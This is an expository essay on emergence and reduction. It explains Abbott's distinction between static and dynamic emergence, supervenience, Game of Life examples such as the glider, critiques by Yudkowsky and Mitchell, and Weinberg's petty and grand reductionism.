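# Static and Dynamic Emergence, and Whether Higher-Level Properties Reduce to Lower-Level Rules

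## What emergence and reduction mean

Emergence occurs when a whole with many parts has properties that the parts lack. For example, a piece of gold is shiny, but a single gold atom is not. Graphite and diamond both consist of carbon atoms, but graphite is soft and black while diamond is hard and transparent, because the atoms interact differently. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a physicist's survey ranging from condensed matter to sociology, uses both examples. Reducing a property of a whole means explaining it in terms of the parts and the rules they follow.

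The writer G. H. Lewes introduced the word "emergence" into philosophy in 1875, and philosophers and scientists have argued over its meaning ever since. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes the common core of the concept as two ideas, dependence and autonomy. A tornado's existence depends on the matter in it, down to the smallest particles, yet people can understand tornadoes rather well without knowing any particle physics.

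Beyond that, definitions differ. McKenzie defines emergence by novelty, meaning a property that the individual parts do not have, and points out that nobody has established whether unpredictability or irreducibility is necessary or sufficient for it. Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, also requires robustness, meaning that the behaviour stays the same under different assumptions about the parts. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, object that novelty and surprise are matters of individual judgment, and begin instead with a system's states and how they change. Their starting point is more useful for questions about reduction because it requires a writer to specify both levels before claiming that one does or does not follow from the other.

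### Underlying models, states and runs

An underlying model consists of elements, the relations among them, and any rules for how they change. A state is the condition of all the elements at one moment. A run is the sequence of states that the rules produce.

The standard example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It has no players in the usual sense: a person chooses a starting state, and the rules determine the rest. The elements are the square cells of an unbounded grid. Every cell is either live or dead, and every cell has eight neighbours, the cells that touch it along a side or at a corner. At each step all the cells update at once:

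- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live. Any other live cell dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live. Any other dead cell stays dead.

Three live cells sit in a horizontal row on an otherwise dead grid. The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives. Each end cell has only one and dies. The dead cells directly above and below the middle cell each touch all three live cells, so both come to life. No other dead cell touches more than two. The row becomes a column of three after one step and returns to its original form after the next, and this cycle repeats for ever.

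An observer can describe this run in two ways. The lower-level description lists the live cells at each step. The higher-level description is that a bar keeps flipping between horizontal and vertical. The rules contain no term for bars or for gliders, which are five-cell patterns that travel diagonally across the grid although no cell moves.

### Coarse-graining and supervenience

Moving from a lower-level description to a higher-level one usually discards information. A coarse-graining maps many lower-level states to one higher-level state. Temperature, for example, is essentially the mean kinetic energy per particle (Rizi, 2025, *What is emergence after all?*), so an enormous number of different arrangements of particle speeds have the same temperature.

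In *Emergence Explained* (2006), the computer scientist Russ Abbott uses a row of bits, each on or off, as an example. Five bits have 32 possible states. The lower-level description consists of five statements, "bit 1 is on", "bit 2 is on" and so on, and the higher-level description is the single statement "an even number of bits is on". The higher-level statement is true in 16 of the 32 states (zero counts as even) and false in the other 16. Classifying rows of bits as "even" or "odd" is therefore a coarse-graining that maps 16 lower-level states to each higher-level one.

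Anyone who knows all five bits can work out whether an even number of them are on. Philosophers call this relation supervenience, meaning that no two cases differ at the higher level without differing at the lower. Abbott then removes bit 3 from the lower-level description but keeps the higher-level statement. If the other four bits are on and bit 3 is off, the statement is true. If bit 3 is on too, five bits are on and the statement is false, yet the four remaining lower-level statements are the same. The two cases differ only at the higher level, so supervenience fails. One such pair is enough for it to fail, but in this example every setting of the four remaining bits is compatible with either answer.

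If L(x) is the lower-level description of a case x and H(x) is the higher-level one, then H supervenes on L when L(x) = L(y) implies H(x) = H(y) for every pair of cases x and y. Equivalently, there is a function f such that H(x) = f(L(x)) for every x. A coarse-graining is such a function, so any property it defines supervenes on the level it started from. L need not supervene on H, since knowing that the number of "on" bits is even doesn't determine which bits are on.

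When supervenience fails, the lower-level description is often missing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a perfect forger who copies an El Greco painting down to the placement of every molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes, because that arrangement supervenes on the molecules. Authorship and auction price don't supervene on the molecules, because they depend on the history of the canvas, which a description of its present molecules leaves out.

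Supervenience can also hold but be of little use. Abbott imagines an infinite row of bits and the statement that a bit is on exactly when its position is a prime number. The statement is short and easy to grasp, but it supervenes only on the complete list of bits, since any bit left out could make it false. Abbott compares the lower-level version to a thread-by-thread description of a tapestry, in which the picture disappears.

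### Abbott's definition, and weak and strong emergence

Abbott treats emergence as a relation between a phenomenon and an underlying model. A person must be able to form the concept of the phenomenon without reference to the model, and the model's elements must implement the phenomenon. The flipping bar in the Game of Life meets both conditions, because a child could understand it without knowing the rules, and live and dead cells implement it. Software engineers make the same separation when they write a specification of what a program must do, without depending on the code, and then write code that does it.

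This definition does not depend on surprise. According to Abbott, people often associate surprise with emergence because they tend to notice a pattern before they understand what produces it, which is a fact about the order of discovery rather than about the pattern.

Philosophers commonly distinguish weak emergence, in which the higher-level property follows in principle from the lower level, from strong emergence, in which it does not follow and brings new causal powers. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, stresses the causal powers of a strongly emergent property, which influences the parts of the whole in a way that is irreducible to the properties of those parts. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, stresses that the higher level does not follow from the lower, and calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it "are not deducible even in principle" from truths about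 the lower level.

Patterns in the Game of Life are only weakly emergent. Chalmers uses the glider as an example. Someone who knew only the rules might well not expect it, but its formation follows from the rules and the starting state. A strongly emergent glider would have to do something like bring a dead cell to life when that cell had only two live neighbours. This can't happen, because the rules already determine the next state of every cell. Whether strong emergence is possible in nature is a separate dispute, which Abbott sets aside.

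The meaning of "weak" emergence also varies, which often causes confusion. Chalmers applies the term to higher-level facts that are unexpected given the lower-level principles. Bedau reserves it for facts that a person can derive only by simulating the system. Carroll and Parola give the broader, traditional sense, which is the relevant one here. In that sense, the higher-level property only has to follow in principle from the lower level, even if people expected it and the derivation is short.

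### Three claims behind the word "reducible"

"Reducible", like "emergent", has several meanings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, philosophers have used "reduces to" for a claim about what really exists, for a claim about what explains what, and for the derivation of one theory from another. It helps to separate three claims about how a higher-level property relates to lower-level rules. Up to a point, a person can accept or reject each one independently.

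The weakest claim is that the lower level fixes the higher. This is supervenience, which any reasonable account of reduction requires. Abbott considers two opponents, the physicist Steven Weinberg, who defended reductionism, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that sciences such as psychology and geology are autonomous from physics. Abbott thinks both would presumably grant that the facts of physics fix the facts of the other sciences. They disagree on the main question, which is whether the principles of those sciences follow from the principles of physics.

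That disagreement is about a stronger claim, that someone with unlimited time and intelligence could deduce the higher level from the lower. The lower level can fix the higher level without making it deducible. The philosopher C. D. Broad held in 1925 that the parts of a whole and their arrangement "completely determined" its emergent features, but that nobody could deduce those features, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes. Chalmers holds a similar view of consciousness, which he regards as the one clear case of strong emergence. Metals provide a less contentious example, because their electrical conductivity varies together with their thermal conductivity. Given that law of nature, two metals cannot differ in one without differing in the other, so each kind of conductivity supervenes on the other. But neither logically entails the other.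 Deducing one from the other requires the law as a premise, and a critic can then ask whether the law belongs to the lower level or is an addition to it.

Butterfield takes reduction to be the deduction of one theory from another with the help of added definitions, and supervenience to be the weaker relation that results from allowing infinitely long definitions. The statement about prime-numbered bits fits this well, because defining it through individual bits would take an endless list beginning "bit 1 is off, bit 2 is on, bit 3 is on, bit 4 is off". Butterfield adds that under certain conditions, by a theorem of the logician Evert Beth, supervenience does yield a finite definition. He also holds that behaviour can be emergent even if it can be deduced from the theory of the parts, because he defines emergent behaviour as novel and robust.

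Anyone who claims that a higher-level property is deducible also needs to specify what it is deducible from. Chalmers distinguishes two cases. A property might be deducible from the lower-level laws plus the initial conditions, or from all the lower-level facts throughout space and time. In the Game of Life, the first means working from the rules and the starting state, and the second means reading the pattern off a complete record of every cell at every step, which is far easier. Chalmers suggests it is plausible that a full account of where every atom is would yield a full account of where every molecule is, even if the laws of chemistry did not follow directly from the laws governing atoms.

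The strongest claim is that some person or machine can carry out the deduction in practice. Abbott gives the example of a collision between two billiard balls. A short calculation with vectors and kinetic energy gives the result. The same calculation from quantum states and the electromagnetic force would be impossibly complex, although Abbott does not doubt that those forces are the only ones at work. But Carroll and Parola warn that something a theorist calls impossible to derive may simply not have been derived yet.

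The later sections test deducibility in principle and deducibility in practice, and mostly take it for granted that the lower level fixes the higher.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Some critics doubt that the word "emergence" explains anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, made the best-known case in the essay "The Futility of Emergence" (2007). If emergence means that high-level behaviour arises from the interaction of many low-level elements, he argued, then it applies to everything above the level of single quarks, and calling a market crash emergent is about as informative as saying that it is not a quark. Yet people offer the word as an explanation, above all for intelligence. Yudkowsky suggested removing "emergent" from the sentence, or replacing it with "magic", and checking whether the listener can predict any less than before. In his view the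 listener can predict just as much, and the word does harm because people stop being curious once they have heard it.

Yudkowsky's objection is narrower than his essay's title suggests. He accepts the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows it, such as the claim that chemistry arises from interactions between atoms according to quantum electrodynamics. The right reply to his objection is therefore to supply the model. Calling the flipping bar emergent doesn't explain why it flips. It flips because each end cell has one live neighbour and dies, while the cells above and below the middle each have three and come to life. This explains the flip completely, and counting neighbours in the same way predicts what a row of any other length will do next. The word "emergent" alone can still rule out a rival account. A biologist who calls the order of a bee colony emergent denies that the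 queen directs it, but still has to give the mechanism that produces it.

Some authors respond by defining emergence more strictly. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) requires at least that a coarse-graining compress the description of a system and still predict its behaviour. This excludes a great deal, because most ways of discarding information ruin prediction. Abbott instead accepts a very broad definition, under which anything a person can compute from a state or a sequence of states counts as emergent, including an aggregate's mass and centre of gravity. Bedau would exclude the mass, because the components have mass too. Chalmers considers even the requirement of a property that no part has too broad, since file cabinets and decks of cards have many such properties.

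Abbott concedes that the definition may seem overly broad. Because of that breadth, Yudkowsky's complaint applies when someone says only that a phenomenon is emergent. The definition is informative because it requires the phenomenon to have an implementation, and implementations differ. For example, adding up the masses of an aggregate's parts at one moment gives its mass, while obtaining the flipping bar requires applying the rules of the Game of Life and comparing one state with the next.

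## Static and dynamic emergence

Abbott divides emergent properties into static and dynamic ones. A property is statically emergent if its implementation in the underlying model does not depend on time, and dynamically emergent if its definition refers to how the model changes or stays the same over some period. Abbott also suggests that the two kinds correspond to Weinberg's earlier distinction between petty and grand reductionism.

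Let s₀ be the starting state, s₁ the state one step later, and so on. A static property is a function P(s) of one state. A dynamic property is a function Q(s₀, s₁, …, sₙ) of a run, and its definition compares states at different times. A static property may hold for a long time. For example, a house may have three bedrooms for a century, but a visitor could count them on any one day.

### Cloth, houses and diamonds

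Abbott describes weaving as turning a collection of roughly one-dimensional threads into a two-dimensional cloth. The cloth can cover a surface, while the same threads on a spool would cover almost nothing, even though their material need not change. Anyone who knows where all the threads are at one moment can work out how much of a table the cloth covers.

Abbott's second example is the number of bedrooms in a house. No brick or beam has a number of bedrooms, but a surveyor can count the bedrooms on a floor plan without knowing who built the house or when. The plan fixes the number of rooms, but whether a small room is a bedroom or a study depends on how the occupants use it. Abbott makes the similar point that if all cans were a very different size, the device we call a can opener would not be one. An underlying model that contains only walls and doors therefore leaves out part of what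 makes a room a bedroom.

The third example, which Abbott takes from Weinberg, is the hardness of diamond. Each carbon atom in a diamond bonds to four neighbours, and the bonds form a rigid three-dimensional network. In graphite, each atom bonds strongly to only three neighbours, all in one flat sheet. Weak forces hold the sheets together, so they slide over one another easily, which is why a pencil leaves a mark. Brodu's *A Synthesis and a Practical Approach to Complex Systems* uses the two materials to illustrate static emergence. A diamond and a piece of graphite of equal mass contain the same number of carbon atoms, so an explanation of hardness has to include how the atoms fit together.

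### The motion of a glider

The glider is Abbott's main example of emergence in the Game of Life. In the diagram below, X marks a live cell and a dot marks a dead one. Each picture shows the same sixteen cells, and every cell outside them is dead.

```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
.X..      ....      ....      ....      ....
..X.      X.X.      ..X.      .X..      ..X.
XXX.      .XX.      X.X.      ..XX      ...X
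....      .X..      .XX.      .XX.      .XXX
```

In the first step, the cell at the top and the left-hand cell in the row of three die because each has only one live neighbour. The other three live cells have two or three live neighbours each and survive. Two dead cells, one directly above the left end of the row and one directly below its middle, have exactly three live neighbours and come to life.

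Two cells die and two come to life in each of the next three steps, so the glider always has five live cells. At step 2, its shape is the mirror image of the original across the diagonal. At step 4, the original shape is back, one cell to the right and one cell down. If nothing else on the grid gets in the way, the cycle repeats forever, and after a million steps the glider has moved 250,000 cells right and 250,000 cells down.

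No single frame contains this motion. The frame at step 0 lists five live cells, with no velocities. If the grid followed a rule under which no cell ever changed, the frame at step 0 could be exactly the same, but the pattern would stay where it was. The motion is therefore not a function of the frame, unlike the number of live cells, which is five under either rule.

Whether a property is static also depends on what the underlying model includes in a state. In Newtonian mechanics a state normally gives the velocity of every body as well as its position, so "is moving to the right" is a function of one state. Similarly, the mean kinetic energy of the particles in a gas, which determines its temperature, is static in a model whose states list the particles' speeds. If the states list only positions, computing it requires at least two states. "Static" and "dynamic" therefore describe a property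 relative to an underlying model, as "emergent" does on Abbott's definition.

A pattern can have dynamic properties without changing. In a two-by-two square of live cells, each cell has three live neighbours, so all four survive. No dead cell has more than two live neighbours, so none becomes live, and the square stays the same. Forming a square is a static property, while lasting is a dynamic one because it means that later states match earlier ones. A row of three live cells looks just as stable in a single frame, but it rotates a quarter turn at the next step.

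### Equilibrium objects and autonomous entities

Abbott then divides dynamic emergence by the kind of entity involved. Some entities hold together without a supply of energy. A helium nucleus has slightly less mass than its two protons and two neutrons have separately, and it takes energy to pull them apart. The same is true, to a much smaller degree, of atoms, molecules and the solar system. Abbott describes these entities as being at an energy equilibrium, and calls the dynamic emergence that results when they interact "non-stigmergic". His two examples are bodies that move according to Newtonian mechanics and the quantum wave function, the mathematical description of a quantum system's state. Continuous equations describe both. Physicists can often write equations for the whole system, although solving them may be impractical in all but trivial cases.

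A hurricane lasts only while energy flows through it. The difference in air pressure between the ocean surface and the air far above is larger than normal, which makes warm, moist air rise. At high altitude the air cools and its moisture condenses, releasing heat that warms the surrounding air and lowers its pressure. This maintains the pressure difference, so more air rises. A hurricane is in effect a heat engine that gets its heat from condensation instead of combustion.

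Abbott calls such a thing an autonomous entity, meaning a region of unusual order that uses energy from outside to keep itself going. A hurricane, for example, soon ceases to exist over cold water. "Autonomous" means that the entity's internal organisation shapes how outside forces affect it, and does not imply a will or any exemption from physical law. Organisms, families and corporations are autonomous entities too. Most machines are a mixed case, because energy flows through them but their frames would hold together without it, as a watch's does when its battery is flat.

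Autonomous entities often affect one another indirectly, by changing their surroundings. Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word "stigmergy" for this kind of coordination among social insects. An ant that has found food leaves a chemical trail, and other ants follow it to the food without any ant directing them. Abbott extends the word to markets, flocks of birds and the control of genes. Certain bacteria, for instance, make the enzyme that digests lactose only when lactose is present. Normally a protein sits on the DNA just before the enzyme's gene and blocks it. When lactose enters the cell, it binds to the protein, which comes off the DNA, and the cell begins to make the enzyme.

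Abbott calls dynamic emergence that involves autonomous entities "stigmergic emergence", and he considers it the source of the complexity in nature. Each entity depends on an environment that contains other autonomous entities, which depend on their own environments. He thinks it is virtually impossible to write down equations for such a system as a whole.

The division is less tidy than this account suggests, because energy supply, discrete states and interaction through an environment are separate features, and a system can have one of them without the others. According to Abbott, autonomous entities can take on discrete states, while the elements of non-stigmergic systems do not pass from one discrete state to another. But a hurricane, which consumes energy, is a flow of air and water, and continuous equations describe flows rather well. Imbert (2007) gives the appearance of a tornado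 as an example of something a scientist can derive by solving the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, on a computer. The glider passes through four discrete shapes but consumes no energy, and Abbott does not claim that it is an entity in his sense. Yet he describes grids like the Game of Life as stigmergic, because each cell is part of its neighbours' environment.

*Reductionism, emergence, and levels of abstractions* (Abbott, 2007), a short article, redefines "static" as at equilibrium and "dynamic" as far from equilibrium. Under these definitions the solar system is a static entity, although the movement of the planets is an obvious case of dynamic emergence under the 2006 definitions. The 2007 definitions classify things by what keeps them in existence, while the 2006 definitions classify properties by whether they involve time. The 2006 definitions are more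 useful for questions about reduction because they specify what a derivation has to compute.

### Entities whose matter keeps changing

Abbott holds that an entity at equilibrium supervenes on a fixed collection of parts, but that most autonomous entities do not. A diamond, for example, consists of the same atoms from one day to the next, whereas winds carry air and water into and out of a hurricane, a body replaces its molecules, and a company can outlast all of its original employees.

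Abbott makes the argument precise with the glider. Once the glider has left any finite block of cells, such as a hundred by a hundred, every cell in the block stays dead while the glider continues to cycle through its four shapes. The glider's state changes without any change in the block, so the glider does not supervene on the block. It could supervene only on a set with infinitely many cells along its path. Abbott connects this to hurricanes by imagining that the glider stays still and the grid slides underneath it, so that cells pass through the glider as air passes through a storm.

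Abbott concludes that supervenience is less useful than people might have hoped. The argument is sound, but it applies only to a fixed part of the grid. The state of the entire grid at any step does determine the glider's shape and position at that step. The glider doesn't supervene on a fixed block of cells because the block leaves out something relevant, as the row of bits did when Abbott removed bit 3 from the description. Similarly, tracking the water molecules that were once in a hurricane is a poor way to locate it now, but this doesn't show that the hurricane's position could differ while everything in the atmosphere and ocean stayed the same.

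Kirchhoff (2014), in *In search of ontological emergence*, argues that supervenience cannot capture the emergent features of self-organising systems, because it relates two levels at one time and those features take time to unfold. One reply is to compare whole runs instead of single states. If two Game of Life grids have the same live cells at every step, their gliders cannot behave differently, so the higher-level run supervenes on the lower-level one. Kirchhoff also holds that emergent features have causal capacities that do not reduce to those of the parts. This is a claim of strong emergence, and it needs an argument beyond the fact that the features extend over time.

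The ship of Theseus is an older example of the same issue. The Athenians replaced its timbers one by one until none of the original wood remained, and philosophers have asked ever since whether it was still the same ship. Abbott argued in 2006 that the material ship is not the same, but that the larger entity consisting of the ship and its maintenance persists. In a later paper, *Abstractions and implementations*, Abbott answers in a programmer's terms that the abstraction is the same but the implementation is different.

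### Whether hardness is static

Diamond is the most difficult example to classify as static or dynamic. Its hardness is its resistance to scratching and denting, which is tested by pressing one object into another and looking at the result. That test is a process in time. If a property counts as dynamic whenever its definition mentions what happens next, hardness is dynamic.

A diamond that never leaves its safe is still hard. Its hardness can't be a function of its actual history, because that history contains no scratching. Hardness is a disposition, a property that concerns what would happen under certain conditions. The arrangement of the atoms and the forces between them determine what would happen, and both are present even if nothing ever scratches the diamond. A glider's motion, by contrast, consists of something that actually happens.

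Some dispositions can also be derived without tracking change over time. Abbott, following the physicist Robert Laughlin, points out that one can derive a solid's rigidity and elasticity from the shape of its lattice and the strengths of the forces in it. One way is to compare the lattice's energy at rest with its energy after a slight stretch. The more steeply the energy rises, the stiffer the solid. This calculation uses two arrangements of the atoms but does not follow them from one to the other. Scratching is harder to treat this way because it breaks bonds, and the result can depend on how quickly the load is applied and where the crystal already has flaws.

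Stiffness can therefore still be classed as static if the underlying model treats forces as relations between its elements. Scratch hardness is a borderline case. Cloth has both static and dynamic properties. Its area when spread out is a geometric property, but whether it holds together when pulled depends on friction between the threads, and a full account would describe how they slip.

### What the starting state already fixes

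A more general objection is that a deterministic system seems to have no dynamic properties at all, if "dynamic" means that one state is not enough to fix the property. Let F be the rule that turns each state into the next. Then s₁ = F(s₀), s₂ = F(F(s₀)), and in general sₜ = Fᵗ(s₀), where Fᵗ means applying F t times. Any property Q of a run can then be rewritten:

Q(s₀, s₁, …, sₙ) = Q(s₀, F(s₀), …, Fⁿ(s₀)) = q(s₀)

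Given the rules, q depends only on the starting state. The glider's frame at step 0 already has the property "will be one cell further right and one cell further down in four steps", and an experienced player can recognise a glider in a still picture and point to where it is heading. This is consistent with the earlier comparison between Conway's rules and a grid on which nothing changes, because the frame determines the motion only in combination with the rules.

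So the distinction concerns how people define and compute a property, not which information determines it. The definition of "moves" compares positions at two different times, unlike the definition of "has five live cells". The function q exists mathematically, but the obvious way to find its value is to apply F repeatedly and compare the results. Whether there is a quicker way depends on the rules and the property.

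Whether a property is static or dynamic also does not determine how hard it is to compute. The position of an undisturbed glider after a million steps is a property of a run, but finding it takes only one division by four. Whether the points of a large network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match is a property of a single arrangement. Yet in the worst case, every known method for answering this question takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

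Several philosophers accept that the run follows from the rules but disagree about what this implies. For Imbert, diachronic emergence covers exactly those properties whose derivation from the dynamics of the parts is possible in principle but necessarily complex. In *Emergence in Dynamical Systems*, Collier (2013) sets aside "computational emergence" because it reduces to combinations of program steps, and reserves the word "emergence" for something stronger. The glider is emergent by Imbert's standard if its derivation is complex enough, but is a poor candidate by Collier's. Abbott's definition includes it without any such test.

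The argument from the starting state also works only forward in time, because the rules of the Game of Life determine a grid's future but not its past. A grid with one live cell becomes empty after one step, and an empty grid stays empty, so someone who finds an empty grid can't tell which of the two came before it. A property that concerns how a state came about is therefore not a function of that state, even when the rules are known.

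Under Bedau's version of weak emergence, a person can derive the higher-level fact only by simulating the system. *Synchronic and Diachronic Emergence*, a chapter by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, argues that one of two indistinguishable states can be weakly emergent while the other is not. Suppose a two-by-two square appears after thousands of steps from a disordered start, and no method shorter than simulation would have predicted it. Someone then places the same square on an empty grid. The two squares have the same cells and the same future, but only the one with the long history is weakly emergent. Bedau's concept therefore applies to particular occurrences of a state rather than to a type of state.

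If the rules involve chance, the starting state fixes only the probabilities of different runs. Abbott argues that Laplace's demon, the imaginary calculator that computes the whole future of the universe from its present state, could not predict stigmergic emergence, because autonomous entities depend on one another, do not act in step, and in some cases have quantum events inside them. Only the quantum events would stop a demon with unlimited powers, and only if they are truly random. Mutual dependence just makes the calculation longer. The demon could also, in principle, predict entities that act out of step, as long as the state and the rules determine when each of them acts.

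### Synchronic and diachronic emergence

Philosophers more often use a different pair of terms. Emergence is synchronic when it relates a whole to its parts at the same time, and diachronic when something new appears in the course of time. Some writers treat "static" and "dynamic" as synonyms for these, but the two distinctions are independent. Abbott's own pair concerns what the property is. The other concerns whether its novelty is relative to the parts or relative to an earlier time. All four combinations occur:

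| | Novel relative to the parts | Novel relative to an earlier time |
|---|---|---|
| Static property | A diamond can be stiff although a single carbon atom cannot. | Graphite turns into diamond under pressure, and a stiff material exists where there was none before. |
| Dynamic property | A glider travels although none of its cells moves. | A glider forms out of a disordered start, and something travels where nothing did before. |

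The glider's displacement over four steps depends on what the cells do during those steps. In that sense the relation between the levels is synchronic, even though the property takes time. Gershenson (2022), in *Emergence in artificial life*, uses the terms differently, calling emergence synchronic when the scales involved are spatial or organisational and diachronic when they are temporal. This makes "diachronic" closer to Abbott's "dynamic".

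In 1843, John Stuart Mill described emergence in terms of causes and their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this dynamical account with a synchronic one, in which emergent features vary with underlying conditions but are not caused by them. In *Transformational Emergence*, Humphreys suggests that the later emphasis on synchronic accounts came from the philosophy of mind, where people wanted to know how mental properties relate to physical ones. He argues that this emphasis is unhelpful for other examples. In *Computational and conceptual emergence* (2008), he treats the contrast as one of two axes. The other divides emergence into inferential (what people can derive), conceptual (what concepts they need) and ontological (what exists). Each kind can in principle be synchronic or diachronic.

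Guay and Sartenaer (2016) defend a diachronic account of emergence in *A New Look at Emergence. Or When After is Different*, using the fractional quantum Hall effect as an example. When a current flows through a conductor in a magnetic field, a voltage appears at right angles to both. In the classical effect, which Edwin Hall discovered in 1879, the corresponding resistance rises in proportion to the field. In 1980 Klaus von Klitzing found that it can also rise in steps, at values that do not depend on the material. The energy levels of individual electrons explain those steps. Two years later Horst Störmer, Daniel Tsui and their co-workers used lower temperatures and a stronger field and found additional steps at fractional values such as 1/3 and 2/5. To explain these, physicists had to account for the interactions between electrons.

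Laughlin's explanation involves excitations that carry a fraction of an electron's charge. He regards these quasiparticles as new particles, on a par with electrons even though they depend on electrons to exist. Guay and Sartenaer (2017), in *Emergent Quasiparticles*, take up this idea and distinguish several senses of "new". The organising principles Laughlin appeals to are new in a stronger sense than being unexpected, but they need not be appearing for the first time in the history of the universe. The claim is that these principles do not exist, even potentially, outside the conditions that produce them, so nobody could have deduced them from the laws governing the electrons.

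This goes well beyond the Game of Life, where the rules for the cells are the same before and after a glider forms. The experiments establish that the fractional steps exist, but whether the quasiparticles are fundamental is a matter of interpretation. The Nobel press release for Laughlin's shared prize took the view that they are not, describing them as the result of a "dance of electrons". This is also another case in which the labels do not coincide, because the novelty is diachronic, but a resistance, like hardness, is a response that a material is disposed to give at any moment while the conditions last.

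Other authors doubt that synchronic and diachronic emergence are fundamentally different. Sartenaer (2015), in *Synchronic Vs. Diachronic Emergence*, argues that emergence always has both dimensions. Fletcher (2020), in *Similarity Structure and Diachronic Emergence*, gives a formal account in which the two types differ only in how they mark out the domains where theories apply. A sceptic can add that when graphite turns into diamond, the pressure causes the change and the diamond's properties depend on its atoms in the ordinary synchronic way, so a special diachronic relation has nothing left to explain. The objection is persuasive for diamond, but it would fail for the quantum Hall effect if Laughlin were right that new principles come into being there, which is the point in dispute.

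### Feedback between levels

The philosopher of science Sandra Mitchell (2012), in *Emergence: logical, functional and dynamical*, argues that static accounts leave out the main thing scientists want to know about emergence. She criticizes the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who proposed to reduce a property like pain in two stages. The first is to describe pain by its causes and effects, as whatever is caused by tissue damage and in turn causes winces and groans. The second is to find the physical state that fills this role. Kim assumed that every material object has a unique and complete microscopic description. If so, some physical state will always fill the role, and almost nothing that scientists call emergent will count as emergent.

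Mitchell replies that this method compares snapshots of the higher and lower levels, and leaves out how the higher-level property arises and what keeps it stable. The patterns of a flock of starlings, for example, come from local rules of motion together with feedback, as the birds' movements create a larger structure that then influences how each bird moves. Adding up how each bird flies alone would not yield these patterns.

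Her most detailed example is the supply of nectar in a beehive. A forager returns with nectar and waits for a younger worker to unload it and store it in an empty cell of the comb. When most cells are full, the worker takes longer to find an empty one, so the next forager waits longer, which affects whether it goes out again. The amount of nectar in the hive therefore both influences and results from the behaviour of individual bees, none of which needs to know the total.

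Mitchell and Rob Page also simulated simple insects whose behaviour varied in response to a stimulus and changed the stimulus in turn. A crude division of labour appeared merely because the insects lived in a group. Jennifer Fewell and Page later forced normally solitary ants to interact, and found a division of labour too. The ant experiment shows that the result is not just a product of how someone wrote the program.

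Kim had suspected that a whole which acts on its own parts would have to cause itself, which he called an apparent absurdity. The beehive avoids this because the process is spread over time. The amount of nectar in the morning affects how many bees fly out at noon, and their flights affect the amount of nectar in the evening, so the nectar supply does not cause itself at any one moment. In Abbott's terms, the amount of nectar at noon is a static property, the sum of what the cells of the comb contain. The hive's tendency to send out fewer foragers as the comb fills up is a dynamic property, which no snapshot of the comb would reveal. The philosopher Huneman similarly argues from computational accounts that emergence is better understood through processes than through properties.

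Mitchell's argument is less effective against reduction itself. Every step of the feedback involves particular bees, comb and nectar, and a simulation that tracked each of them would reproduce the regulation without a separate rule for the total. Mitchell also replies that every description is partial, so the complete microscopic description Kim relies on is never available. This may well be true of a hive, but it is false of the Game of Life, where a list of live cells is complete and patterns can still affect their own later surroundings. A defender of Kim can therefore accept feedback and match the hive's regulation over a day with everything the bees and nectar do that day, instead of matching one state with another.

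## Weinberg's petty and grand reductionism

Abbott matched static and dynamic emergence, which are kinds of property, to a distinction Weinberg had drawn eleven years earlier between two views about explanation. Weinberg introduced it in "Reductionism Redux", an October 1995 essay in The New York Review of Books responding to the papers from a 1992 symposium on reductionism at Jesus College, Cambridge. Several contributors had attacked reductionism, and Weinberg thought part of the trouble was confusion about what the word meant.

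Petty reductionism holds that things behave as they do because of the properties of their constituents. Weinberg's example is the diamond, which is hard because its carbon atoms fit together neatly. Grand reductionism holds that all of nature is the way it is because of simple universal laws, to which all other scientific laws in some sense reduce. Weinberg makes an exception for initial conditions and historical accidents, such as the size of the Earth and the shape of its orbit, which affect the weather. He borrowed the two names from criminal law, which used to distinguish petty from grand larceny.

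Weinberg's main example of grand reductionism is the weather. Physics and chemistry explain how air and water vapour behave, and that behaviour explains cold fronts. Weinberg accepts that a forecaster may do better to think about fronts and thunderstorms than about the underlying physics and chemistry. He denies only that any laws of weather are logically independent of physics. Theories of air, water and radiation are "deeper" than theories of fronts only in the sense that the theories of fronts are in principle mathematical consequences of them.

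### Why Weinberg thought petty reductionism was spent

Weinberg did not think petty reductionism worth defending fiercely, and he suspected that it had reached its end in physics. Physicists say loosely that a proton consists of three quarks. But a close look at a quark would reveal a cloud of quarks, antiquarks and other particles around it, some of which occasionally bind into protons, so for a moment one could say that the quark consists of protons. At this scale, physicists can no longer use "consists of" to rank particles from larger to smaller. The equations of the standard model, the theory of all known elementary particles, describe fields, and a particle is just a bundle of a field's energy.

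This argument applies only to elementary particles. A diamond is still made of carbon atoms, and Weinberg's general view is that studying a thing's constituents sometimes, but not always, explains it.

Weinberg's example of an explanation that doesn't refer to constituents is Einstein's explanation of Newton's law of gravitation. In general relativity, gravity is the curvature of space and time, and Newton's law follows as a very good approximation where gravity is weak and bodies move much more slowly than light. This explanation doesn't depend on what the Sun or the planets are made of, but it is still a grand reduction because a more general principle explains a less general one.

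### Arrows of explanation

Weinberg had already worked out most of the grand doctrine in a talk for the three-hundredth anniversary of Newton's *Principia*, which *Nature* printed in December 1987 as *Newtonianism, reductionism and the art of congressional testimony*. According to Weinberg (1987), scientists who discover a generalisation always ask why it is true, and the answer lies partly in contingencies and partly in other generalisations. If each principle is a dot on a chart, one can draw arrows to it from the principles that explain it. Weinberg claims that the arrows, followed backwards, all seem to come from a common source.

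The 1995 essay describes one such chain. Darwin and Wallace explained adaptation by heredity and natural selection. Twentieth-century biologists explained heredity by genes and mutations, and Crick and Watson explained the genetic mechanism by the structure of DNA. Weinberg added that scientists with a large enough computer could explain that structure as a solution of the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics.

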